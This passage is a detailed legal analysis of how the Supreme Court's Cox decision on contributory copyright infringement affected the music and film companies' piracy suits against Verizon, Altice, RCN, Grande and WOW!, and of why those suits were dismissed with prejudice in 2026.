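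Sotomayor compared those regional providers to the middlemen in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold gun manufacturers responsible for sales to drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

The concurrence therefore did little to help copyright owners who were suing other providers. Their notices also identified a connection rather than a person, so claims based on notices alone would probably have failed under Sotomayor's approach too.

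The two approaches could lead to different results if a provider knew more about the customer. Sotomayor imagined a man who walks into a shop and asks for a new connection because another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking contributory liability. Under an aiding-and-abetting rule, a court could at least ask whether the seller intended to help him pirate, since the seller knows who he is and what he has done.

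Sotomayor also accused the majority of making the DMCA safe harbor obsolete. If a provider faces no liability for ignoring repeat infringers, it has little reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions. Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. A provider that promoted piracy could still be liable, but Sotomayor doubted that it would qualify for the safe harbor, which requires a reasonably implemented policy against infringement.

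The labels had argued that Congress must have assumed in 1998 that providers could be liable in cases like this one. Thomas replied that the DMCA creates only defences. That is persuasive on whether the Act makes providers liable, but it does not explain what the safe harbor is for. Sauer and colleagues explained more fully that Congress could not have known when it passed the Act how courts would apply contributory infringement to the internet, so it could sensibly protect providers that had a termination policy without deciding whether the others were breaking the law. On this view, the safe harbor was useful while the law was uncertain, even if the Supreme Court later decided that providers had not needed it. Sotomayor was right, though, that the ruling removed most of the incentive to disconnect repeat infringers. The remaining incentive comes mainly from vicarious infringement claims,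 since the safe harbor protects access providers against those too.

### What the Court left undecided

The Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious infringement, the claim that the Fourth Circuit had rejected because it found no direct profit from the infringement. A defendant can profit directly without taking a share of each infringing sale. Rushing gave the example of a flea market where cheap pirated records attracted customers, who paid the operator for admission and parking. Napster profited similarly, because pirated music attracted users and its future revenue depended on having more of them. But AOL was not liable for infringement on an online forum that its subscribers could reach, because there was no evidence that customers had joined or stayed for the pirated material.

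The labels tried several ways of showing that Cox resembled the flea market more than AOL.

| The labels' evidence | Why Rushing found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Cox considered subscribers' monthly payments when deciding whether to terminate them | Cox would have received the same fees if everyone had stopped infringing |
| About 13% of traffic was peer-to-peer, and over 99% of peer-to-peer use was infringing | Nothing showed that customers bought the service, or chose Cox over a competitor, in order to infringe |
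| Home subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more per month, on average, than those with one or two | They might have wanted faster service for lawful streaming or games, or for a household with many users |

Household size could explain the difference in monthly payments, which looks like the labels' best evidence. A larger household is likely to need a faster connection and has more people who might infringe. The labels' own expert did not claim to know why any customer had bought a more expensive plan.

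Sauer and colleagues agreed with the Fourth Circuit and compared Cox to a landlord who charges a fixed rent whatever the tenant does. They contrasted this with a dance hall, where a band that plays popular songs without a licence brings in paying customers. Cox kept collecting fees from infringers it did not disconnect, but they replied that a landlord who declines to evict an infringing tenant also wants to keep the rent and still has no financial interest in the infringement.

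The Supreme Court turned down the labels' petition on this part of the ruling, No. 24-181, in June 2025. It gave no reasons, according to the docket for *Sony Music Entertainment, et al., Petitioners v. Cox Communications, Inc., et al* (2024). The labels had therefore already lost their other claim against Cox when the justices ruled on contributory infringement the following year.

Copyright owners can still bring vicarious claims against other providers, but they would have to prove control as well as profit. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether Cox had the right and ability to supervise its subscribers. Thomas wrote in his description of the facts that internet providers "cannot directly control how their Internet services are used". Providers are likely to quote that line, although he was not deciding a vicarious claim. Copyright owners can reply that Cox could disconnect its subscribers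 and readily did so over unpaid bills.

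## The record labels' suits against Verizon and Altice

The law firm Oppenheim + Zebrak represented the music companies in both suits, and whole passages of the complaints are nearly identical. Both complaints mainly alleged that the provider kept selling internet access to customers after repeated infringement notices about them, because it wanted their monthly fees. The suits differed in who brought them and in how close they were to trial when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Cox*.

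### Who the plaintiffs were

All 34 plaintiffs in the Verizon case were record companies. They belonged to Universal, Warner, Sony or the smaller ABKCO, and they sued only over sound recordings. Media Confidential's *Music Publishers Drop Verizon Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) mistakenly called them music publishers. Universal, Warner and Sony also own publishing businesses, but those businesses took no part in the suit.

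Twenty-seven publishers and 26 record companies, all from the Warner and Sony groups, sued Altice. According to their *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint*, the record companies, not the publishers, had sent Altice the infringement notices. The publishers could still use the notices as evidence, because anyone who copies a recording also copies the song performed on it.

Universal was not among these plaintiffs. It had sued Altice a year earlier in the same Texas court, together with BMG and Concord (*Plaintiffs’ Original Complaint*), and Altice settled that case in 2024.

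### What the labels alleged

| | Verizon | Altice |
|---|---|---|
| Date of complaint | July 12, 2024 | December 7, 2023 |
| Size of the provider | 9 million consumer broadband and 115 million consumer wireless connections | Nearly 5 million customers in 21 states |
| Notices from the plaintiffs | More than 340,000 since February 2020 | More than 70,000 from February 2020 to November 2023 |
| Most notices cited for one IP address | 4,450 | 926 |
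| Written policy on repeat infringers | Verizon's policy is to terminate them "in appropriate circumstances" | Altice "reserves the right" to suspend or terminate them |
| Advertising cited | Speed of downloading a film and of sharing large files | Speed of downloading albums |

In their *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint*, the labels said that thousands of Verizon subscribers had drawn 20 or more notices each and that more than 500 had drawn at least 100. The 4,450 notices about a single address went out on at least 659 days between March 2021 and August 2023.

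The labels treated that address as one subscriber, but they could not check whether the same customer had used it for all 29 months. The 500 heavy infringers also made up only about one in every 18,000 of Verizon's consumer broadband connections, so it is hard to believe that the company depended on their fees. That does not excuse Verizon for ignoring notices about them.

The labels also described Verizon's "Anti-Piracy Cooperation Program", under which Verizon would look up IP addresses and forward copyright owners' notices to subscribers. They alleged that participants had to pay fees, waive their copyright claims, indemnify Verizon and keep the terms secret, and that Verizon limited the number of notices it would forward. Copyright owners who refused these terms could send notices to a special email address. The labels said they had sent hundreds of thousands there, and that Verizon neither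 forwarded them nor kept count of the subscribers they concerned.

Verizon must have known that the labels might sue. The two sides had already signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the time limit for suing, and Verizon had agreed in it that the labels could sue in New York.

Warner and Sony said less about what happened to notices inside Altice. They alleged that Altice "did nothing", but elsewhere in the complaint they acknowledged that it might have forwarded some notices to subscribers. They relied more on individual examples, such as a Texas address that drew 502 notices in about five months, and on the difference between Altice's conduct and its published policy.

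Altice's policy was weaker than Verizon's. Altice reserved a right to disconnect infringers "in its sole discretion", while Verizon stated that it would terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Altice might have had to defend both the wording and the enforcement of its policy to claim the DMCA safe harbor.

In both complaints, the music companies also said that the provider had "undoubtedly" disconnected many customers for not paying their bills. Unlike the labels in *Cox*, they gave no figures. Neither Verizon nor Altice had handed over its records yet, so the labels wrote "undoubtedly" in place of evidence they hoped to obtain later.

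### Verizon's motion to dismiss

On September 5, 2024, Verizon asked the New York court to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Verizon Pushes to Dismiss Copyright Suit Over Music Downloads* (2024). The labels had sued under the Copyright Act and, for recordings made before February 15, 1972, the Music Modernization Act. Bloomberg Law described their claims as alleged violations of the DMCA, but the DMCA was relevant only as a possible defence.

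Verizon's motion to dismiss accepted, for the sake of argument, the allegation that the company had not acted on the notices, because a court takes the allegations as true at this stage. This helped Verizon's defense, since inaction made it easier to deny having contributed to the piracy. TorrentFreak's *Verizon Asks Court to Dismiss Music Labels’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reported that Verizon "readily admits" it did not act on the notices, but the passage it quoted from the motion says only that Verizon "allegedly did nothing".

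Its main authority was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the 2023 ruling on ISIS's use of social media. Verizon's argument had three steps:

1. Contributory infringement comes from the common law on helping a wrongdoer, which requires "culpable action, not passive inaction", in the words that MediaPost's *Verizon Battles Record Labels Over File-Sharing By Subscribers* quoted.
2. Under *Taamneh*, a communications provider that knowingly declines to remove wrongdoers from its service is guilty only of inaction.
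3. Ignoring the labels' emails was inaction of the same kind, so it could not make Verizon liable.

The labels had tried to avoid this result by describing Verizon's conduct as an action, saying it was "continuing to provide" a connection to known infringers. Verizon called this wordplay. The conduct can be described as either action or inaction, since a provider supplies the connection every day but makes no new decision to do so. The choice of verb therefore settles little. The important question is whether the law gives a provider any duty to stop, and *Taamneh* helped Verizon on that point.

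Verizon overstated the importance of *Taamneh*, though, by calling it "decisive". The victims in that case had not alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the attack, so the link between the service and the harm was remote. The link was direct in the labels' suit, because they alleged that every infringement they sued over had taken place on a Verizon connection. The notices also identified particular accounts, and the labels could argue that this knowledge made Verizon's inaction more culpable than Twitter's.

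Frontier, another provider, had already made this argument and lost. Film and record companies had brought piracy claims against Frontier in its bankruptcy, and it asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss them because of *Taamneh*. The copyright owners replied that the ruling had not changed the standard for secondary copyright infringement. The court held a hearing in March 2024 and denied the motion. Six months later, Verizon told the judge in its own case that this would be the "first district court to consider the issue". That may be literally true, because a bankruptcy court's rulings do not bind a district judge, but it made the question seem newer than it was.

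Verizon also disputed the vicarious liability claim, saying that it neither controlled its subscribers' piracy nor profited from it. It relied on the Fourth Circuit's ruling earlier that year that Cox had earned nothing extra from infringement. It complained that the labels had made "a calculated choice not to sue" the people who had shared the music. Complete Music Update's *Previous music piracy judgements against ISPs were “wrong” says Verizon* (2024) noted that the American record industry had once sued thousands of such people and had given up because the lawsuits did not work.

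The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion before the case stopped in 2025. Verizon read the common law to mean that a provider could still be liable if it did something culpable to help an infringer. In *Cox*, Justice Thomas, who had also written the *Taamneh* opinion, then set a narrower test for liability than Verizon had asked for.

### Altice's position

Altice had already asked the Texas court to dismiss the BMG case and failed, as Music Business Worldwide noted when Warner and Sony sued. Warner and Sony cited that ruling in their complaint, and the same judge oversaw both cases. A similar motion by Altice to dismiss their case would have had little chance, and no ruling on one has been found.

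Altice nevertheless viewed the law much as Verizon did. In 2024 the two companies and Frontier filed a joint brief urging the Supreme Court to hear Cox's appeal. They wrote that the Fourth Circuit had ignored the traditional limits on aiding and abetting, and that a business is not liable merely because it "knows some people are using its product for nefarious ends", according to MediaPost's *Verizon, Others Want SCOTUS To Intervene In Battle Over Music Piracy*. Cox had cited *Taamneh* in its petition too. By autumn 2024, several large providers were making the same argument in different courts. Altice had more at stake in the Supreme Court than Verizon did, because Altice's trial judge had already let such a claim proceed.

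### Why both cases stopped in 2025

In June 2025, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal, which raised the question on which the contributory infringement claims against Verizon and Altice depended. A judge who went ahead with either case risked applying a rule that the Court was about to change.

In Texas, the two sides jointly asked for a pause. The court granted it on July 15, 2025, postponing the trial and the remaining pre-trial deadlines until the Supreme Court had ruled. Communications Daily's *Court OKs Stay of Altice Music Piracy Suit* (2025) reported the order two days later. Music Business Worldwide's *Major labels and ISP Altice seek more time* (2026) dates the pause to August 2025 and mentions the cancellation of jury selection that month, but the parties gave the July date in a later court filing.

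Verizon also asked for a pause in July, according to RightsTech's *Verizon Seeks Copyright Suit Stay Pending Supreme Court Ruling* (2025). The labels seem to have resisted. Law360's case page, *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Verizon Communications Inc. et al* (2024), lists a July 22 report in which plaintiffs said the Supreme Court's decision to hear *Cox* was no reason for delay. Moreno's *Music Cos. Drop Verizon Copyright Suit After Cox Decision* (2026) reports that the New York case eventually stopped.

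The music companies were probably more willing to wait in Texas because the Altice case was much further along. The order of July 15 was the 318th document on its docket, and Warner and Sony were about to pay for a trial whose result *Cox* could have undone. The Verizon docket had only 55 documents when that case ended nine months later, so the labels could have continued for some time without spending nearly as much.

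### From the ruling to the dismissals

The Texas court had ordered the parties to report on the state of the case within 14 days of the Supreme Court's decision, which came on March 25, 2026. The report was therefore due on April 8. The lawyers conferred on April 2, and on April 6 they filed a *Joint Motion for Extension of Time to File Status Report* (2026), asking for another 14 days to analyse *Cox* and consult their clients. Nothing in the motion suggested a dismissal. But on the same day, the Supreme Court cancelled the judgment against Grande, which removed any doubt that the ruling would affect other providers.

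The parties had proposed April 22 as the new date for their report. That day they filed a *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii)* (2026) covering every claim in the Altice case.

The Verizon parties filed their stipulation on the same day. Reports on that case mention no earlier filing about *Cox*, so there is no public record of what the two sides discussed in the four weeks after the ruling. The *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii)* (2026) in New York has the same terms as the one in Texas. It dismisses the case with prejudice and has each side pay its own costs, expenses and lawyers. Jeffrey Gould of Oppenheim + Zebrak signed both for the music companies. The shared date and wording suggest that the companies made one decision about the two cases, although Universal and ABKCO had a say only in the Verizon case.

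Broadband Breakfast reported that the parties had told the judges they had settled, but neither stipulation mentions a settlement or a payment. Neither mentions *Cox*, although the timing makes the connection obvious, and Media Confidential wrote that the companies had cited the ruling when they dropped the Verizon suit.

The judge in New York dismissed the Verizon case on April 24. Four days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that the Texas court had not yet officially closed the Altice case, and later coverage gives no closing date. The delay made little practical difference because a stipulation signed by all parties takes effect without a judge's order. In July, Music Business Worldwide described both suits as having ended in April.

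### Whether any allegation could have shown inducement

TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* summarised the contributory claims in both cases as knowledge of infringement and a failure to act. That was no longer enough after *Cox*, so the music companies would have had to satisfy one of the two parts of that decision's test.

The music companies had no case that Verizon's and Altice's internet services were tailored to infringement. Both complaints cited an estimate by the network company Sandvine that BitTorrent accounted for nearly 3% of global internet traffic in 2021, and nearly 10% of uploads. Even if every BitTorrent transfer had been illegal, about 97% of traffic would not have involved BitTorrent piracy. The music companies gave no separate figures for Verizon or Altice, but the larger share of peer-to-peer traffic on Cox's network had not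 been enough to show tailoring.

Inducement was a closer question because both complaints relied on more than the notices. The music companies alleged that each provider had "encouraged" infringement and quoted its advertising.

The best evidence of this kind was a commercial for Suddenlink, a brand that Altice used until August 2022. It told viewers "You download songs" and promised them a hundred albums in the time a competitor would need to deliver one. Since hardly anyone buys a hundred albums at once, a jury might have taken this as a reference to piracy. But it also makes sense as an ordinary boast about speed, and people could buy albums as lawful downloads. Warner and Sony did not say when the commercial ran, so it may have run before December 2020, when the infringements they sued over began. The labels also lost their case against Cox even though it had advertised in a similar way.

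The advertising evidence was even weaker in the Verizon case. Verizon had said that a customer could download a high-definition film before the popcorn was ready, but the labels' claim was about music. Verizon had also promoted its upload speeds as an advantage for "sharing large files". That line is more suggestive, because BitTorrent users upload as well as download, but people also send large files for work or share home videos. The labels had also cut words from the middle of Verizon's sentence, so their quotation did not include all the uses Verizon had in mind.

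If the labels' account of the Anti-Piracy Cooperation Program was accurate, Verizon went beyond silence by designing a system that discouraged copyright owners from reporting piracy. But inducement means encouraging the people who infringe, and Verizon imposed the program's terms on copyright owners. It also required them to keep the terms confidential, so subscribers had no obvious way of learning about them. Like the missing filters in *Grokster*, the program might have supported other evidence of intent, but the labels had nothing comparable to Grokster's pursuit of Napster users.

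The remaining claim was that Verizon and Altice had made their networks a "safe haven" for infringement. The music companies reasoned that subscribers saw that nobody enforced the rules, felt safe and continued to infringe. They also alleged that the worst infringers "knew" Verizon would not disconnect them despite the notices. This is hard to reconcile with their allegation that Verizon never passed on the notices they emailed. Subscribers who had never heard of those notices could have noticed that they faced no consequences, but they could hardly have taken Verizon's inaction as its response to the notices. In any case, *Cox* treats lax enforcement as a failure to prevent infringement, and both providers had published rules that forbade infringement.

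The result would have been different if the music companies had found, for example, a sales script that recommended a faster plan for pirating music, or an advertisement promising that Verizon never acted on infringement notices. A plaintiff seldom has such material at the start of a case but may obtain it when the two sides exchange evidence. The labels had made little progress towards that stage against Verizon. Warner and Sony had come within weeks of a trial against Altice, so they had probably seen most of the evidence they would get.

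*Cox* did not end the vicarious claims, although Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels’ $2B+ copyright lawsuit against Verizon jointly dismissed* suggested that it had. The music companies could have used the same advertising and lax enforcement to argue that the chance to pirate music attracted customers and led them to buy faster plans. The labels in *Cox* had failed to prove this. By agreeing to dismiss all claims, the music companies gave up the chance to look for better evidence.

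## The film companies' suits against RCN, Grande and WOW!

In the same week that the labels gave up their cases against Verizon and Altice, 27 film companies ended theirs against RCN. Film producers commonly set up a separate company for each film, and many of the 27 had the same owners. Twenty-six of them had also sued WOW!, a provider based in Colorado. Of the 28 plaintiffs named on the front page of the WOW! complaint, 13 were Millennium Media or its affiliates, including the companies behind *The Hitman's Bodyguard* and *Rambo V*. Four more were affiliates of another independent producer, Voltage Pictures.

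Kerry Culpepper, a lawyer in Hawaii, represented the film companies in both cases. RCN and WOW! each called the companies "copyright trolls", a term for copyright owners who make their money from lawsuits rather than their works. The label was unfair because the companies had released films in cinemas with stars such as Sylvester Stallone, although they did sue often.

### Smaller claims and wider demands

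The film companies sued over far fewer works than the record labels did. Their suit against RCN initially covered 32 films, which limited statutory damages to $4.8 million. The list of recordings in the labels' case against Verizon was more than 500 times as long.

The film companies also made a claim that had been rare in piracy suits, under Section 1202 of the copyright statute. It forbids knowingly distributing a work with false or altered "copyright management information", such as its title, to help infringement. People who upload pirated films often add the name of a piracy site, such as YTS or RARBG, to the file name. The companies argued that subscribers broke the law by passing on these files, and that the provider was responsible. In their *Second Amended and Supplemental Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024) against WOW!, they sought up to $25,000 for each of more than 350 violations,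 or at least $8.75 million.

The film companies wanted court orders as well as money. They asked the Colorado court to make WOW!

- disconnect subscribers who drew more than three notices within 72 hours and did not contest them,
- block the foreign piracy sites on the US government's annual list of "notorious markets", and
- give them the names of infringing subscribers on an ongoing basis.

They had also asked for a termination policy and site blocking in the Grande case. Such orders could have affected a provider more than the damages. A block would have applied to every WOW! customer, including those never accused of piracy. The disconnection rule, which a household could have triggered in one weekend, was also much stricter than Cox's old policy of considering termination after 13 notices in six months.

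The film companies stressed that the piracy sites had foreign servers because of section 512(j) of the copyright statute. Under that section, a court can still order an access provider that qualifies for the DMCA safe harbor to disconnect particular subscribers or to block a particular site outside the United States. The film companies could therefore hope for a blocking order even if the safe harbor protected WOW! from damages.

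### The New Jersey ruling of 2022

RCN asked the New Jersey court to dismiss the whole case. Judge Georgette Castner rejected most of its arguments on October 11, 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers’ Repeat Infringer Lawsuit Against ISP RCN Can Move Forward*. Castner let the contributory claim proceed because the film companies said they had sent RCN 5,400 notices and RCN had kept serving the subscribers involved. The Supreme Court rejected this theory of liability in *Cox* about three and a half years later.

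Castner's reasoning on vicarious infringement matters more now because *Cox* did not change that doctrine. RCN's policies reserved the right to block files it suspected were illegal, which Castner accepted as a sign of control. On profit, RCN pointed out that it charged a flat fee. Castner answered that the chance to pirate without losing service could draw customers, and cited advertisements with the line "Download an HD movie in a Snap".

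Eric Goldman criticised both points in *Another Rough Copyright Ruling for Internet Access Providers*. He thought that courts had stopped in the 1990s treating such contract terms as evidence of control, and joked that RCN could reduce its risk by advertising a terrible connection. His criticism of the advertising point is fair, since people want fast connections for many lawful purposes. The Fourth Circuit took much the same view of Cox's customers in 2024, but it had trial evidence, while the film companies only had to make a plausible allegation.

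Castner dismissed the film companies' separate claim for an order blocking The Pirate Bay, YTS and other sites, because an injunction is a remedy rather than a claim in itself. The companies could still ask for a block if they won on one of their other claims. Site blocking, like damages, therefore depended on whether RCN was liable for what its subscribers did.

### Attempts to enlarge the cases

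The film companies tried to add plaintiffs to all three suits after filing them, with different results.

| Case | What the film companies wanted to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RCN (New Jersey) | 14 plaintiffs and 343 works | The judge admitted some plaintiffs but refused Screen Media, which owned most of the works |
| Grande (Texas) | More copyright owners and the monitoring firm Irdeto | Grande successfully objected |
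| WOW! (Colorado) | More copyright owners and monitoring firms, and over 300 films | The number of films rose from 57 to about 375, and the maximum copyright damages from about $8 million to $56 million |

Screen Media Ventures, a film distributor, tried to join the RCN case, which would have added more than 320 works and two more piracy-tracking systems. Magistrate Judge Tonianne Bongiovanni thought this would be unfair to RCN. The film companies replied that two lawsuits would be more work than one, and in December 2023 Screen Media filed its own suit over 324 works. According to TorrentFreak's *RCN Faces Another Multi-Million Dollar Piracy Lawsuit*, the new case was practically identical to the original. Its maximum copyright damages were $48.6 million, several times as much as in the original.

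Screen Media's suit was dismissed in 2024, long before *Cox*. TorrentFreak later noted the dismissal but gave no reason for it. Screen Media's parent company, Chicken Soup for the Soul Entertainment, filed for bankruptcy that June, as Hill (2024) reported in *The owner of Redbox DVD kiosks just filed for bankruptcy*. Screen Media was part of the bankruptcy too, according to ION Analytics. Money trouble could explain why it stopped suing RCN, but nothing public connects the dismissal to the bankruptcy.

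### The Reddit subpoenas

To win on vicarious infringement, the film companies needed evidence that customers chose a provider because it tolerated piracy. They looked for it on the discussion site Reddit, where people had written anonymously about their providers. In January 2023, they subpoenaed Reddit in the RCN case for the identities behind nine accounts. Reddit identified one user, and the film companies withdrew their request for another.

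Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler protected the anonymity of the remaining seven users in *In re Subpoena to Reddit* (2023), a ruling of the federal court for Northern California. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so the film companies had to show, among other things, that the users' identities were directly relevant to a central claim and that they could not get equivalent evidence elsewhere. The companies could not say whether four of the seven had been RCN customers. Two others had described how RCN could reset a modem or redirect a browser, which RCN itself could explain.

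Beeler found the last user a closer call, because this person had looked into RCN before switching to it and told someone who asked about infringement notices that RCN "seems fairly lax". But the comment also praised the absence of data caps, and it was older than the conduct in the lawsuit. Beeler doubted that one anonymous customer could be an irreplaceable source. Her suggestion of asking RCN was only a partial answer, since RCN's records would probably not have shown why people signed up. But a jury would have learned much more from a survey of subscribers than from a single comment.

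In July 2023, Beeler refused a similar request connected with the Grande case because the film companies had not shown a "compelling need", Gizmodo reported. In their third attempt, which concerned Frontier, the companies asked only for the IP addresses of six users. Their lawyer argued that the users would stay anonymous because an IP address is not a person, according to TorrentFreak's *Reddit Doesn’t Have to Share IP-Addresses of Piracy Commenters, Court Rules*.

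That argument was hard to reconcile with the film companies' case against the providers. Three months later, the film companies told the Colorado court that notices listing IP addresses had given WOW! the "specific identities" of infringing subscribers. Both statements could be partly right, because only the provider can match an IP address to an account.

The third attempt failed in February 2024, and a district judge, James Donato, rejected it again that May. According to the digital-rights group EFF, he found the request too burdensome but said at the hearing that it raised no First Amendment issue, since the users had been discussing copyright infringement. Screen Media and another distributor appealed in June, according to the PacerMonitor docket *In Re Reddit, Inc* (2024). The appeal was still pending in March 2025, when the Ninth Circuit accepted another brief in *In re Subpoena to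 Reddit* (2025). By then a bankruptcy trustee was listed in place of Screen Media.

### How the RCN and Grande cases ended

The film companies and RCN filed their *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* on April 21, 2026, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. It covers the whole case and leaves each side to pay its own costs and legal fees. It gives no reason and mentions no settlement.

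Both sides signed the filing, although the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from April 2026* (2026) describes it as a motion by the film companies in light of *Cox*. The link to *Cox* is an inference, but a reasonable one given the timing and the similarity between the film companies' contributory claim and the one the Supreme Court had just rejected. TorrentFreak wrote more cautiously that the ruling "likely plays a role".

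The film companies dropped their case against Grande on October 27, 2023, even though Grande had failed to get it dismissed. In Astound Broadband's *Movie Producers Drop Copyright Lawsuit against Texas ISP* (2023), the company's general counsel, Jeff Kramp, said that Grande "did not pay a cent". He said the plaintiffs had examined Grande's policy on repeat infringers and decided that the case was not worth pursuing. The film companies' lawyer declined to comment to TorrentFreak.

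Kramp also said that the outcome "completely vindicates" the policy. That overstates the result, because no court had ruled on the policy in that case. But his explanation for the withdrawal is plausible, even though the labels had beaten Grande in 2022. The notices in the labels' case ended in April 2017. The film companies sued in 2021, and the three-year time limit would normally have confined their claims to infringements from 2018 onwards. Grande said that, under its policy, it was disconnecting customers accused of infringement, so the film companies may have faced a stronger safe-harbor defence than the labels had.

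No film case against Grande remained when the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. The RCN dismissal had no legal effect on Grande either, since Grande was not a party to that case. The two providers are easy to confuse because Astound owns both, the same law firm defended them, and many of the same film companies sued them. The Supreme Court had also revived the labels' separate case against Grande only 15 days before the RCN film case ended.

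### WOW! and the undecided safe harbor

The WOW! case lasted longest and came closest to testing how *Cox* would apply to a film suit. The film companies said their agents had sent WOW! more than 33,750 notices about more than 13,000 IP addresses, an average of fewer than three per address. Some addresses had drawn many more, including one that had drawn 110 before WOW! disconnected the subscriber's account in March 2021, after a letter from the film companies' lawyers.

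About two-thirds of the notices, at least 22,100, concerned nine films, and over 6,600 concerned *The Hitman's Bodyguard* alone. But those nine films could have brought at most $1.35 million in statutory damages. Most of the potential $56 million came from the films added later, and WOW! objected that nothing showed it had received notices about them, according to TorrentFreak's *WOW Asks Court to Throw Out Filmmakers’ Expanded Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

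For a few subscribers, the film companies had better evidence than notices. The operator of YTS had kept records of its registered users, including their email addresses, IP addresses and downloads. The film companies found WOW! addresses in those records and cited signed statements from two subscribers. This evidence helped answer the objection that an IP address does not identify an infringer, but it did not show that WOW! had wanted anyone to infringe.

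In March 2025, Judge Daniel Domenico refused to dismiss the expanded case. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Liability Lawsuit Against WOW! Survives Dismissal Attempt* reported his reasoning that WOW! did not need to know about every film, because its alleged failure to investigate so many notices suggested that it had deliberately avoided learning more. Domenico also rejected the argument from *Twitter v. Taamneh* that Verizon was making in New York, because WOW!'s subscribers had used its connections to commit the infringement itself. That distinction no longer helped the film companies a year later, when *Cox* required intent even where the infringement took place on the provider's own network.

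Domenico allowed the vicarious claim to continue largely because of comments on Reddit. One commenter had called WOW! "amazing on torrents", reported never receiving a notice despite downloading an "outrageous" amount of data, and recommended WOW! to someone who wanted a provider less strict about downloading. These remarks connected a customer's loyalty to the provider's tolerance of piracy, which the labels' evidence against Cox had not done. But they came from one person about ten years earlier, and Domenico warned that screenshots would not be enough at trial. The film companies would have needed the commenter's testimony or something equally reliable, which is why the failed subpoenas mattered.

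Both sides then asked Domenico to decide the safe-harbor question without a trial. WOW! pointed to its written policies and its procedures for handling complaints. The film companies said the company did not meaningfully enforce them. In March 2026 Domenico ruled for neither side, writing that a "reasonable juror could find for either side" on several disputed facts. The order became public only after the case ended.

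No jury decided the question. The parties filed a joint stipulation of dismissal with prejudice, and the court closed the case on May 28, 2026. Each side paid its own costs. TorrentFreak called the dismissal a settlement but found no mention of a payment.

The film companies titled their main claim "Contributory Copyright Infringement based upon material contribution", the test that the court dropped in *Cox*. Under that test, losing the safe harbor could have been disastrous for WOW!, because evidence that it had ignored its own policy would also have helped prove the claim.

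After *Cox*, a badly enforced policy on repeat infringers was no longer enough to establish contributory liability, because it shows neither inducement nor a service tailored to infringement. The law firm Mintz (2026) wrote that plaintiffs cannot use defects in a provider's policy to get around these requirements.

The film companies' other evidence was unlikely to show that WOW! had encouraged infringement. WOW! had advertised one of its faster plans as a "great choice for anyone intensively downloading or uploading content". That comes closer to describing BitTorrent use than most advertisements for speed do, but it also describes someone who backs up videos or works from home. The film companies also complained that WOW! could have forwarded notices, suspended accounts or slowed BitTorrent traffic, but under *Cox*, failing to prevent infringement does not count as encouraging it.

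The safe harbor could still have mattered for the vicarious claim. But the film companies would first have had to persuade a jury that tolerating piracy attracted customers, and their best evidence was an old comment by someone they had not identified.

### Other film suits

Film companies had settled with at least two other providers before *Cox*. They wrote to Earthlink in 2020, offering to settle out of court, and later sued it. The two sides reached a tentative settlement in September 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Earthlink Reaches ‘Tentative’ Settlement with Filmmakers to End Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. Frontier settled with film companies in 2025, shortly before a trial and a few weeks before it settled with the labels, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels and ISP Frontier Settle Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

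Film companies also sued Verizon, separately from the labels, so the dismissal of the labels' suit would not have ended theirs. TorrentFreak listed the film companies' suit in April 2026 but did not say whether it was still open.

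## How the dismissals work and why the plaintiffs accepted them

All three April dismissals used Rule 41(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which sets out how a plaintiff can withdraw a federal lawsuit. The table is based on the rule's text in Crushendo's *Rule 41*, current through November 5, 2026.

| Route | When a plaintiff can use it | Does a judge have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the plaintiff | Before the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) | No |
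| Stipulation | At any stage, if every party that has appeared signs | No, except in class actions and a few other special cases |
| Court order | At any stage, if the plaintiff asks for one | Yes, and the judge can set conditions |

A group of film companies led by Voltage Pictures took the first route in September 2022. They had sued AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, and they withdrew all three suits within weeks. TorrentFreak (2022) found no explanation in the notices, and the rule does not require one. The companies remained free to sue again.

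Warner and Sony no longer had that option against Altice because their case had come close to trial. They needed Altice's signature or the judge's permission to drop the case, and the judge could have made them pay part of Altice's legal bill as a condition.

The labels suing Verizon probably had more freedom to withdraw. A motion to dismiss like Verizon's does not end a plaintiff's right to drop a case by filing a notice. Unless Verizon had also served an answer, the labels could have dropped theirs without its agreement and kept the right to sue again, but they agreed to give up that right.

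Since a judge does not review an ordinary stipulation, the parties can keep the bargain behind it private. In a Houston lending case, the Justice Department and the defendants filed a stipulation of dismissal with prejudice after the judge had questioned parts of their proposed settlement. They planned to carry out the settlement without court oversight, according to Orrick's *DOJ voluntarily dismisses predatory lending case* (2026).

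### What "with prejudice" rules out

A stipulation of dismissal leaves the plaintiff free to sue again unless the parties write otherwise. The music and film companies agreed to dismissal "with prejudice", so they cannot sue the same provider again on the same claims, just as if they had lost. In the Verizon case, the labels cannot sue again over the infringements they alleged in their July 2024 complaint.

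The dismissal does not necessarily bar claims over later infringement. In *Lucky Brand v. Marcel* (2020), a trademark dispute, the Supreme Court held that an earlier suit generally does not bar claims based on events after the plaintiff filed it. If Verizon began to advertise a plan as a way to pirate albums, the labels could sue over the infringement that followed, even if it involved the same songs. They would have more trouble suing over a song that subscribers shared before July 2024 but the labels left off their list, because the bar can extend to claims the plaintiff could have brought in the first suit.

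The bar also applies only to the parties and others closely tied to them. BMG and Concord did not join the suit against Verizon, so its dismissal would not stop them from suing Verizon themselves.

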